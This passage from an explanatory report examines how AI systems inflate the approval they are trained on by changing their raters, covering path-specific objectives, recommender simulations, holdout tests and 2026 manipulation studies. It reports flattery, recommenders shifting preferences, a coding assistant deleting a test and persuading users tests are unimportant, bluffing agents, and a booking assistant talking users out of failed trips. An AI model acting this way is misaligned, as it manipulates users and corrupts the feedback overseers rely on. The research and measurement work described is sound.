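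This happens because the default is reset to Bob's actual state before each decision. If it started from his state before the first showing, the system would score the content by natural Bob's ratings and stop. The designer would then be using the opinions Bob would have held without the system, which have their own drawbacks.

Carroll and colleagues criticise the assumption of stability, arguing that stability is difficult to assess in practice and that the recommender simulation itself suggests many real domains lack it. They therefore include side effects in their own definition of an influence incentive. In their example, a system rewarded only for behaving as randomly as possible has no instrumental control incentive on people's opinions, because its reward doesn't depend on people at all. But if random behaviour happens to move those opinions away from where they would otherwise have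 gone, every optimal policy will move them, and they count that as an influence incentive.

The broader definition covers more problems, but it is harder to turn into a training method. Penalising every departure from a person's natural development would discourage teaching as well as radicalisation. The path-specific objective penalises neither, and it works best where deliberate influence is much more dangerous than accidental influence. The evidence on chatbots doesn't settle whether this is true of influence on human judgement. Even the neutral AI in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial changed its users a little, but the trial doesn't show that this harmed them.

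### What experiments can recover

To use the objective, a developer has to estimate what reward an action would bring if the person were in a state that the action did not produce. For a single decision, an experiment may be enough. Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, show how to find the best action by this measure from as few trials as possible. In the notation used here, with z for the person's possible states, they estimate

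Σ P(approval | a, z) · P(z | ā).

The first factor comes from people who received action a, and the second from people who received the default.

Suppose a developer randomly gives users either a plain or a flattering reply, then records their mood and whether they approve.

| Reply | Users in a good mood afterwards | Approval in a good mood | Approval in a neutral mood | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
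| Plain | 30% | 80% | 60% | 66% |
| Flattering | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

The flattering reply gets higher overall approval. But if it were followed by the same mix of moods as the plain reply, its approval would be 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%, lower than the plain reply's 66%.

The calculation is valid only if nothing unmeasured affects both mood and approval, and here something probably does. Users who stay in a neutral mood after being flattered may be unusually hard to please, in which case their 40% understates how a typical user in a neutral mood would rate the reply. Shrivastava and colleagues note that no one can test this assumption from the data alone. Their method also needs more trials when the important states are rare. If flattery almost always worked, the developer would have few neutral users to learn from. They tested the method on a large advertising dataset, so its performance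 on approval is unknown.

A deeper obstacle appears when the system acts over several steps. Say a coding assistant's advice changes a user's program today. Tomorrow, the program affects both how useful the assistant's next repair is, which the objective counts, and how much the user cares about tests, which the objective excludes. To compute the score, the developer needs the program as the advice left it for the first effect and as the default would have left it for the second, but no experiment can give the same user both programs.

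Statisticians call a variable like the program a *recanting witness*, because it resembles a witness who gives two different accounts of what happened. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when path-specific effects can be estimated from experiments. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states their result for graphs with no hidden variables, where an effect can be recovered if and only if there is no recanting witness. In the model of Farquhar and colleagues, the robust state just after the first action is a recanting witness, so the problem arises in nearly every case with more than one step.

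A simulator avoids this problem because the developer can run the same simulated user twice with the same random events. Without one, the developer has to make further assumptions about what would have happened otherwise, or accept a different quantity. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) restates questions about causal paths so that future randomised trials could answer them, but the restated questions no longer closely match the usual definitions when there is a recanting witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) examines a newer substitute that replaces the witness with a random draw, its "twin". This effect can be identified from data, but it may differ from the original effect, and even its sign is guaranteed to match only under a further condition.

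Farquhar and colleagues reply that a developer can tolerate some inaccuracy. A wrong guess about how the person would have changed leads to wrong scores, but the system still can't raise its score by changing the person's state, as long as the guess doesn't depend on the system's action.

### When something else reveals the change

That reply assumes that the model of the reward attributes the effect of a changed judge to the judge's state. A model learned from data may attribute it to something else. Farquhar and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman with a related warning that a system with no incentive to influence a delicate state may still do so systematically if that state and the reward carry information about each other.

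For example, suppose a coding assistant deletes a test and can present the deletion with either a short note or a long talk about fast development. After the note, users still know little about fast development and still care about tests, and they rate the deletion 3. The talk teaches them about fast development and persuades them that tests don't matter, and they rate it 8. The developer treats the users' standards as delicate but is happy for their knowledge to change.

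To score the talk, the developer needs the rating of a user who has learned about fast development and still cares about tests, but the data contain no such user. One model that fits the data perfectly assumes that ratings depend on how much users care about tests, and it predicts a 3. Another that fits equally well assumes that ratings depend on what users know, and it predicts an 8. With the second model, the assistant gets the same reward for the talk as it would if the developer had excluded nothing.

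More data would help if some users learned about fast development without losing interest in tests. But such users may be unusual in other ways, and a system trained to please them might suit nobody else. The developer could also treat knowledge as delicate. That would remove the false 8, but the system would also get no credit for teaching users something useful.

### When a rating is the only reward

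After the researchers excluded the recommender's effect on preferences, it could still learn to earn clicks by finding suitable articles. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compares two simple games that differ in whether the agent still has something to learn after a similar exclusion.

In one game, an agent is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and an opponent sees its choice and decides whether to attack. The agent earns 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for acting according to its strength, which for a weak agent means retreating. A weak agent earns 2 points if it bluffs by defending and isn't attacked, but only 1 if it honestly retreats and is attacked, so ordinary training teaches it to bluff. When the researchers removed the agent's influence on the opponent from training, the only remaining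 incentive was the point for acting according to its strength, and the agent learned to be honest.

In the other game, the agent sees a number and reports it to a player who has to guess it. The agent earns points only through the player's guess. With that influence removed, every report earned the same, so the agent learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that using the method this way rules out teaching and persuading as well as deception. They had more success with *shielding*, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps a safe one if the check fails. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games, but it needed a safe policy to start from and had to check every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

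Training on approval resembles the guessing game, because the whole reward passes through a person. The developer therefore has to let the judge see and understand the action while holding their standards and mood at the default. The objective becomes

E[Σ R(S_t, A_t; θ̄_t)],

where θ̄_t is the cognitive state the judge would have had at step t under the default. Each term is genuine approval by the working definition, so a path-specific objective for approval amounts to an instruction to maximise genuine approval.

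The formula doesn't supply those ratings. Someone has to model how the judge would have developed without the system's influence, and how that judge would rate actions they never saw. Training will then favour actions the model overrates. Suppose an uninfluenced user would rate an honest answer 6 and a flattering one 5, but the model overrates flattery by 2 points. The flattering answer then scores 7, so training favours it, even though the system gains nothing by changing the user.

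Carroll and colleagues outline one way to build such a model, by learning from many people in different cognitive states. If someone else is now in the state Bob would have been in, that person's ratings can stand in for his. This works only if different people can share a cognitive state in the relevant respects, the same influence changes them in the same way, and the data cover all the states that matter. The developer also has to know which state each person is in. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of observing psychological states, such as beliefs, as an unsolved problem for their method.

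## Measuring how much of the approval was induced

A developer who cannot keep induced approval out of training may still be able to estimate how much there is. The developer can probably ignore it if it accounts for 2% of an assistant's ratings, but if it accounts for half, high ratings are poor evidence that the assistant is good. Researchers have measured several things they call influence, but most of them are not induced approval.

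### Four quantities that can come apart

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy that always does nothing, π_noop. Let ξ = (θ_1, θ_2, …, θ_H) be the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through over H steps. The person's *natural reward evolution* is P(ξ | π_noop), the probability distribution over these sequences when the system does nothing.

A system has the *power to influence* a person if at least one policy available to it would produce a different distribution. A particular policy, π, *influences* the person if

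P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop).

An *influence incentive*, as defined earlier, exists if this holds for every optimal policy.

These definitions compare states of the person, while the *induced share* of approval compares ratings. With θ_t for the judge's actual state at step t and θ̄_t for their state under the baseline, the share is

Σ [R(a_t; θ_t) − R(a_t; θ̄_t)] / Σ R(a_t; θ_t).

The share is the induced approval divided by all the approval the system received. It can exceed 100%, as it does for Bob's three showings, and it makes sense only when the total is positive.

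Earlier examples show how the four quantities differ. In Ben's case, "doing nothing" means showing plain posts, and in the clickbait reader's case it means showing good articles.

| Case | Power to influence | Influence exerted | Influence incentive | Induced approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step horizon: the system shows Bob conspiracy content ten times | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,800 |
| Two-step horizon: the system leaves Bob alone | Yes | No | No | 0 |
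| Two-step horizon: a badly trained system shows Bob the content twice | Yes | Yes | No | 200 |
| A recommender shows Ben provocative posts | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| A myopic recommender shows a trusting reader ten clickbait articles | Yes | Yes | Yes | −18 |

With a two-step horizon, the system gains no more by showing Bob the content than by leaving him alone, so it has no incentive to show it. If it shows the content anyway, it still changes Bob and inflates his second rating. Checking a system's incentives is therefore not enough to tell whether its ratings are inflated.

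An influence incentive is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it covers side effects such as Ben's agitation. It is also narrower in one respect because it excludes Cara's calm, which the recommender benefits from but does not alter.

All three of Carroll and colleagues' definitions only classify a policy as influencing users or not. A policy that changes one user in a million counts as influencing users, so almost any real product would qualify. To learn whether the effect matters, a developer needs to measure how large it is.

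### Estimating the effect of a recommender before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate, before anyone uses a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences. The method starts from records of what an existing recommender offered each user in past sessions and what the user picked.

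Preferences do not appear in such records, so the researchers assume a rule that connects preferences to choices. They represent an item, x, and a user's preferences, u, as lists of numbers, and x · u is the item's value to that user. Among the items on offer, the probability of picking x is proportional to

e^(β x · u),

where a larger β means more predictable choices.

They then train a neural network to estimate a user's preferences from the session so far. Training feeds this estimate into the choice rule and adjusts the network until the predicted choices match what users picked next, because there is no record of users' true preferences to train on. In the process, the network learns how preferences tend to change after people see particular content.

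The researchers forecast the effect of a new recommender by simulating a user's choices in a loop. The network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender offers some items, and the choice rule selects one. The researchers add that choice to the record, which the network uses to estimate the user's next preferences. Repeating the whole simulation many times gives a range of possible futures.

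Finally, the researchers score each chosen item twice, once by the preferences the user has at that point, u_t, and once by baseline preferences, ū_t. The difference is

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · ū_t].

This is induced approval, with the value of the chosen items in place of ratings. The paper's two baselines are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that offers items at random.

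The same scores can also guide training. In place of current value alone, the recommender maximises

E[x_t · u_t + ν₁ x_t · u_start + ν₂ x_t · u_random],

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the two baselines. The researchers weighted all three terms equally. A recommender can no longer do well just by moving users to preferences that are easy to satisfy, because two of the three terms ignore the move.

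In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule that forbids any departure from the natural evolution and maximises current ratings within that limit. In most of their examples, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. Penalising influence instead lets the system accept some influence in exchange for some value, but someone has to choose the weights.

### What the recommenders scored

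The researchers tested the method on simulated users so that they could check its estimates against known preferences. They generated 10,000 sessions of ten steps each and trained the network on 7,500 of them. Each simulated user gradually adopted more "convenient" preferences, meaning ones that the content they expected to see would satisfy. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain by shifting other users toward those preferences.

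The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs and calculated from the true preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender scores highest of the four when judged by users' current preferences, but slightly below zero when judged by their initial preferences. The gap is 7.57 points, so its whole score under current preferences came from changes in what users preferred.

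The myopic recommender did not plan ahead, yet its gap is 5.71 − 1.99 = 3.72, or about two-thirds of its score. This supports the earlier evidence that short horizons reduce influence but do not eliminate it.

The penalty lowered the long-horizon recommender's score under users' current preferences by 2.21 points, to 5.28. Its choices scored 6.21 under users' initial preferences, so their preferences had still shifted, but in a way that made them value its choices less.

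Carroll and colleagues use the sum of the three scores as a rough measure of true value. Penalised long-horizon training scores 16.05 on this measure, and unpenalised training scores 6.33. Part of this advantage is automatic, because the penalised recommender was trained on the quantities that make up the sum. Its users' preferences also stayed visibly closer to both baselines, which is more independent evidence.

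### Errors in the learned model

A real developer would have only the network's estimates. For the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, the network estimated a score of 5.58 under current preferences and 1.28 under initial ones, while the true scores were 7.49 and −0.08. The estimated gap was therefore 4.30 instead of 7.57, so the network underestimated the induced part by more than 40%. With random recommendations as the baseline, the estimated gap was 3.53 and the true gap was 8.58, an underestimate of nearly 60%.

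The network still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, so a developer could have used it to choose between the two. But a developer who had set a limit of, say, five points of induced value would have wrongly passed the unpenalised recommender.

The choice rule is another possible source of error. If people click on things they do not value, the network will infer preferences they do not have. The researchers tried a deliberately wrong rule, and the estimates remained fairly accurate. They also found that a worse rule led to worse predictions of users' next choices. That gives developers a partial check, because they can observe choices but not preferences.

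The simulation cannot show how large these effects are in real people. The researchers took the rule for how preferences change from economics and set up the environment so that a system trained over a long horizon would find something to exploit. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulation leaves out, and learning them might take far more data.

### The baseline decides the answer

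The induced share changes with the baseline, even when the recommender, the users and their choices stay the same. Dividing each gap in the table by the score under current preferences gives the following shares.

| Recommender | Induced share, compared with initial preferences | Induced share, compared with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 65% | 65% |
| Long-horizon | 101% | 115% |
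| Myopic, penalised | 42% | 50% |
| Long-horizon, penalised | −18% | 13% |

For the penalised long-horizon recommender, even the sign of the induced approval depends on the baseline. By changing its users, the recommender lost approval compared with who they were before, but gained some compared with who they would have become under random recommendations. Both figures are valid because they measure different effects.

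Initial preferences are the easiest baseline to record, but using them means attributing every later change to the system. Using preferences under random recommendations as the baseline allows for some change, but a random recommender also influences its users, who adapt to what they expect it to show them. In the simulation, these users' preferences drifted towards the region opposite the one the trained recommenders favoured, which helps to explain why the unpenalised long-horizon recommender looks even worse by this baseline.

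Nobody can observe how people would change if they knew about all the available content and could choose freely among it, so Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a substitute.

Removing the system altogether is hard to define as a comparison, because a service often has no natural way to do nothing. A news site, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to pick one of the two kinds of content as the default, and they describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary. They argue that developers should be more cautious about influence where the do-nothing policy is especially hard to define.

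Someone who doesn't use one chatbot may use another instead. Suppose a user rates a flattering answer 8 after a year with one company's assistant. The table shows invented ratings of the same answer by four versions of that user.

| Version of the user | Rating | Induced part of the actual rating | Induced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual user | 8 | | |
| The user a year earlier | 5 | 3 | 38% |
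| The user after a year without any AI | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| The user after a year with a rival assistant | 7.5 | 0.5 | 6% |

If the company had never released its assistant, this user would probably have chosen the rival, so 0.5 is a reasonable estimate of the difference the company made. The rival could do the same calculation and also get a small number. Each company could conclude that it had barely changed the user, even though a year of using either assistant moved the user's rating by 1.5 points or more.

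A baseline of people who use no AI has the opposite problem. Such people become rarer each year and may be unusual in other ways. They may also read AI-written articles and talk to friends who use AI. A developer can at least report the induced share under several baselines and say what each one leaves out.

### Detecting feedback in a live system

Simulations can miss ways of influencing people that nobody thought to include. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposed a test that does not require a list of them. The test is for predictors that help to cause what they predict. For example, a search engine might predict which results are news, partly from how many clicks they get. If it features those results, they get more clicks, and it then rates them as even more newsworthy.

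Let ŷ_t be today's prediction. The paper defines feedback as

ŷ_{t+1}[ŷ_t] − ŷ_{t+1}[∅].

The first term is tomorrow's prediction after the system has published today's prediction. The second is what tomorrow's prediction would have been if the system had never published a prediction. Induced approval is a difference of the same form, and again nobody observes the second term.

Switching the predictor off would reveal whether the system affects its own future inputs, but other software often depends on the predictor, and it may be unclear how that software should behave without it. Wager and colleagues instead add a small random number, ν_t, to each prediction before the system uses it. Because this number is unrelated to anything else, if tomorrow's predictions are higher where today's random number was higher, the system must be affecting its own future inputs.

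In the simplest version, raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by γ, and the estimate is

γ̂ = Cov(ŷ_{t+1}, ν_t) / Var(ν_t).

With n examples, the standard error of this estimate is roughly the natural spread of tomorrow's predictions divided by the spread of the added noise and by √n. Suppose the natural spread is 1 and the noise spread is 0.1. Detecting a γ of 0.05 at two standard errors then takes about 160,000 examples. If today's prediction already explains 90% of the variation in tomorrow's, the analyst can subtract that part first and needs only about 16,000.

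The researchers tried a more flexible version of the method on a search engine's classifier, with about 100,000 data points from its logs. They added artificial feedback using about half a dozen rules that deliberately broke the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the prediction. The method still recovered the general shape of the feedback. Because the feedback was simulated, the test shows that the calculation works, but not that the real classifier affected its own inputs.

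A developer could adapt the idea to approval by randomly making an assistant slightly warmer with some users and slightly cooler with others for several weeks, then asking all of them to rate the same new answers. If users of the warmer assistant rated the answers higher, the earlier warmth must have affected their ratings.

This would leave part of the effect unmeasured. Wager and colleagues note that their method cannot recover feedback that is the same at every level of the prediction, so they set the average to zero. Likewise, comparing slightly more warmth with slightly less cannot reveal a change that any use of the assistant would produce. To measure that change, the developer needs a comparison with people who have not used the assistant.

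### A holdout test of approval

Websites routinely run A/B tests, but most end before users have had time to change. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) distinguishes the effect of a change during the test from its effect once users have adjusted their behaviour. The Google team wanted to know whether seeing more or fewer advertisements changes how inclined people are to interact with them later. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) suggests that much of the method would also work for other long-term changes in how people use a website.

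A company could randomly withhold an assistant from some new users for several months, then ask both them and regular users to rate the same answers without revealing which system wrote them. For each answer, the difference between the two groups' average ratings estimates the induced approval.

As in the ideal experiment described earlier, everyone has to rate the same answers. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues already had a control group that used no AI, so one extra session in which all groups rated the same answers would have measured induced approval directly.

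The answers should also vary in kind. Suppose holdouts rate a plain answer 7.0 and a flattering one 6.9, while regular users rate them 7.4 and 8.1. Regular users add 0.4 points to both answers, and decoupled training could cancel that shared increase. They add another 0.8 points to the flattering answer, which decoupled training could not cancel.

The test would have to last long enough for people to change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a month of repeated use of a relationship-seeking AI raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 percentage points, but a single session had no detectable effect a month later. A one-day holdout would probably have missed the change.

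It would also need many people. If ratings vary by about 2 points from person to person, a standard rule of thumb puts the number needed to reliably detect an average difference of 0.1 points at about 6,400 people in each group. Few academic teams could study that many people, though a large company could do it easily.

The company would have to collect ratings even from people who had stopped using the assistant, so that their departure did not raise the average. It should also record which other assistants the holdouts used during the test, since that determines which baseline they represent. Rating logs that do not follow users over time, like those in the study of Claude conversations, cannot replace such a test.

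Even a well-run holdout test gives an average for a group. It would not show which users had changed, or whether they had learned something or been misled.

### Manipulation tests on people in 2026

Developers have begun to test how far their models can change people. The largest of the 2026 studies, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It included nine experiments, with separate ones on public policy, investment and food supplements in each country.

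Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Another third talked to a model with the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

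On public policy and investment, both versions of the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did. They also made people more willing to sign petitions and to invest their bonus. The results on supplements were weaker, and the model without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

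In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, but it was about equally effective in both cases. Counting manipulative remarks therefore does not measure influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in people's beliefs.

The baseline matters here too, because the cards also push readers towards one side. The study therefore measures how much more persuasive a conversation is than a page of arguments. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of people change sides after talking to the model and 15% do after reading the cards. The odds of changing sides are then about 2.4 times as high with the model. If the cards also persuade 30%, the model appears to have no effect, even though its conversations are the same. Akbulut and colleagues think something like this may partly explain the supplement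 results, because the cards on that subject were unusually persuasive.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an experiment with an older model, GPT-4o, in which beliefs moved by about 16 points on average after manipulative conversations. A repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people gave almost the same figure. The average is of absolute changes, so it includes people who moved away from the model's position. Nobody checked later whether the changes lasted.

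Other evaluations measure what the model does without involving people. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six simulated settings, including bargaining, sales and sorting email. They compared the models' rankings in five of the settings and found that a model's rank in one was almost unrelated to its rank in another, with an average correlation of 0.055. A low manipulation score in sales would therefore give a developer little reason to expect honesty in a debate, and neither score would measure the model's effect on people.

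### Whether these tests measure later approval

None of these evaluations measures induced approval of the system itself. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate the model's helpfulness and knowledge, but only once, at the end. People who read the cards had no conversation with the model to rate, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. In the experiments for *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants reported their general trust in AI before and after a persuasive conversation. This measures change in the judge, but general trust in AI is different from a rating of a particular answer.

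A system can change people's beliefs and still lose their approval, so belief change is not a reliable substitute for the missing measurement. In the experiment by Naveed and Fain, people who talked to the accuracy-first version had about five times the odds of becoming less confident in their opinion as people who talked to the default version. They were also less satisfied, averaging 3.76 compared with 4.41. The confidence finding is uncertain because it weakened when the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

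The closest existing design is in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers randomly decided whether the adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. They used the fifth to test how that history affected people's willingness to follow the adviser's advice.

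When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the adviser with a good record 67% of the time and the one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without that information, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the adviser's record made no difference in that case. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

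The experiment gives people different histories with an adviser and then tests them in the same way, as a holdout test would. But it measures whether people follow advice, and a user can follow advice without liking it or dislike advice that turns out well. Afterwards, each participant rated only the adviser they had used. Having everyone also rate the same few answers would show whether their history with the adviser had changed their approval too.

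Reliance on the adviser was high from the first of the five conversations, did not grow, and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. They may have brought that trust from earlier experience with other assistants, in which case the baseline of an experiment that starts on the day of recruitment would include it.

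## When a changed judgement is still the person's own

A holdout test can show that months with an assistant raised its users' ratings, but not that the rise is a fault. Suppose a pupil rates a demanding maths exercise 3 in September and, after a year with a good tutor, rates a similar one 8. Without the tutor, the pupil would still have given it a 3, so by the working definition, 5 of the 8 points are induced approval. But the pupil now knows more mathematics and understands what the exercise is for, so a developer who trained the tutor only on genuine approval would discard the better-informed opinion.

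Therapy raises the same problem. People see a therapist to change, and a patient may come to value a blunt remark that would have made them quit in the first week. Excluding approval that the AI system caused is therefore only clearly right when the system has made the person a worse judge, and we can't tell whether it has from the size of the change.

### When a person's selves disagree

Carroll and colleagues describe such situations with the term *normative ambiguity*. For each cognitive state θ that a person could reach, one can look for the policy π that maximises

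E_π[Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ)],

which scores every step by that one state, whatever state the person is in at the time. The situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best for every θ. Bob's case is ambiguous, because his two selves want opposite policies. The person whose ratings all rose by 20 points is a different matter. Both versions of that person prefer inaction, so one can fault a system that influences them without deciding which version has authority.

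In another of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a takeaway. Perhaps she has thought it over, or perhaps the assistant learned in training that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than nagging her about her diet. In the second case, she ends up sincerely content, but her earlier self would be horrified.

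It would help to judge Alice's life from no particular moment in it. Derek Parfit considered this in the early 1980s and rejected it as a practical possibility, because people make every evaluation at some point in their lives. Parfit also set out two rival views of rational choice. On the present-aim theory, people should act on what they want now, without giving special weight to what they will want later. On the self-interest theory, they should do what is best for them in the long run. When Alice asks for the takeaway, the present-aim theory favours ordering it, while the self-interest theory may favour refusing. But someone still has to decide whether Alice's earlier or later standards define "best".

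### The same numbers with a happier story

The answer seems easy in Bob's story because few people would side with the conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues show how much that impression depends on the story by using the same structure to tell a different one, in which Diana's AI personal trainer can nudge her off the couch.

| | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Original state | Natural | Tired |
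| What the system can do | Show conspiracy content | Nudge her to work out |
| Rating of this in the original state | −100 | −100 |
| State it produces | Conspiracy theorist | Energised |
| Rating of this in the new state | +100 | +100 |
| Effect of doing nothing | Bob returns to his natural state | Diana becomes tired again |

Energised Diana even wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, although she knows she won't welcome it then.

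Without the labels, Bob's case and Diana's are the same problem, so any rule that uses only the states, probabilities and ratings must treat them alike. If we should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no such rule can get both right. Causal influence diagrams have the same limit. In both cases a path runs from the action through the person to the rating, and the effects along it are equally strong, so a method that removes the incentive to convert Bob also removes the incentive to get Diana off the couch.

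One could object that the description leaves out what matters, such as Diana's health or whether what Bob reads is true. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on these omissions. But they doubt that anyone could list everything relevant for a system that affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once. They are also unsure about Diana, who may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

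### Whether the person endorses the change

A changed judgement can be a person's own even if they did not want the change beforehand, because people often can't endorse a change until they have been through it. Prior endorsement distinguishes the pupil who signed up for lessons from Bob, who did not want his change, but tired Diana did not want hers either. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) describes someone who assigns a value of 12 to a child-free life and 8 to life as a parent. If they adopted a child, they would come to assign 4 to the child-free life and 128 to life with their child. If prior endorsement were required, a parent's love for an adopted child would not count as the parent's own.

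Earlier wishes do seem to deserve authority in cases of temptation. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media, but knows that once logged on they will want thirty, and that afterwards they will again wish it had been five. They might install an app that logs them off. The wish for thirty minutes is brief, and the person rejects it both before and after. But if people let their earlier wishes override later ones throughout their lives, they could never act on a new value.

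The test could instead come after the change. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed this for *nudges*, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented without removing any of them. Under their "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given time to reflect and all the relevant evidence. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that this test is weak because some nudges produce the values by which people then judge them. If a government had nudged the reluctant parent into adopting, the parent would be grateful, as Influenced Bob would be.

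Requiring endorsement both before and after would rule out both cases. But Pettigrew describes another would-be parent, for whom even this isn't enough:

| | Value of child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

This person prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards it passes the test. But adopting takes them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12.

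Pettigrew's solution is that people should choose using a weighted average of the values held by their past, present and future selves. A nudge is legitimate if the option it promotes has the higher average both before and after the nudge. Suppose the present self counts three times as much as the future one. For the unhappy parent, adopting is then worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge fails this test. For the happy parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free, so the nudge passes.

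That second result is awkward, because Pettigrew began by calling the same nudge intuitively illegitimate. The weights hardly matter, since the future self's 128 is so large that any weight above 1/30 gives the same result. An AI system could exploit this, because averaging over selves rewards it for making the people it influences more fervent. With the same weights, and doing nothing valued at 0, converting Bob is worth ¾ × (−100) + ¼ × 100 = −50 before the change, so it fails. If the system could make influenced Bob so fervent that he rated the content at 400, the sum would be +25, and conversion would pass both before and after the change.

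Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. That could exclude the conspiracy theorist and keep energised Diana, but only by relying on a moral view of their values, which the ratings don't supply.

People might also judge a change differently if they knew how it came about. Telling them would expose many cases of deception, since a customer who learns that a chatbot lied usually withdraws their approval. This test works less well once the person's values have changed. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child. When the parent finds out, they are still glad, because they would not otherwise have had this child. Asking which values the parent would prefer to have does not help either, since that preference has probably changed too.

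Another difficulty with the idealised version of the test is that it requires us to imagine the person free of irrational thinking, and theorists disagree about what is irrational. Pettigrew mentions someone who, because of a nudge, pays £200 a month into a pension instead of £140. Whether they would approve on reflection depends on whether caring little about one's distant future is irrational or a legitimate preference.

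### How the change came about

Tests of endorsement rely on the person's own verdicts, so they cannot distinguish Bob from Diana, whose verdicts match. A different approach is to examine how each person reached those verdicts. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable and can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways. AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

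One criterion is whether the change came through reasons and evidence. A coding assistant might show its user that a group of tests has caught no faults in five years, and the user might then care less about them. Another assistant might keep telling its user that only timid programmers write tests. Both users could end up with the same opinion and give the same ratings, but only the first has learned something relevant.

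But evidence can mislead even when all of it is true. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes. And influence that bypasses argument is not always objectionable. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the harm smoking does, yet the pictures don't clearly manipulate anyone. Diana's outlook changes because she exercises, and the parent's because they love a child, so both changes would fail a strict test of reasons.

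In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster studied *adaptive preferences*, which shift, without the person intending it, to fit what the person can get. This kind of change involves neither argument nor a manipulator. The title refers to the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The booking assistant in the experiments by Williams and colleagues exploited something similar when it talked users out of trips it had failed to book.

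A developer could check for this by repairing the booking tool and seeing whether the wish to travel returns. If it does, the user's contentment was poor evidence that the assistant had served them well. Still, adapting to a limit that nobody can remove may be wise, and someone who has found new pleasures after a permanent injury would resent being told that those pleasures aren't real.

Another criterion is whether the person could have resisted. Carroll and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of influence by awareness and assent. Persuasion is influence that people know about and meaningfully agree to. Coercion is influence they know about but don't agree to. Manipulation is covert, so they can neither consent to it nor resist it.

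It is unclear what people have to know about a system's influence for a changed judgement to still be their own. Most users know that a recommender is choosing their videos, but few know how developers trained it, and the developers may not understand what it has learned. Researchers can't rely on asking users whether a system has changed them, because the question may prompt users to say yes.

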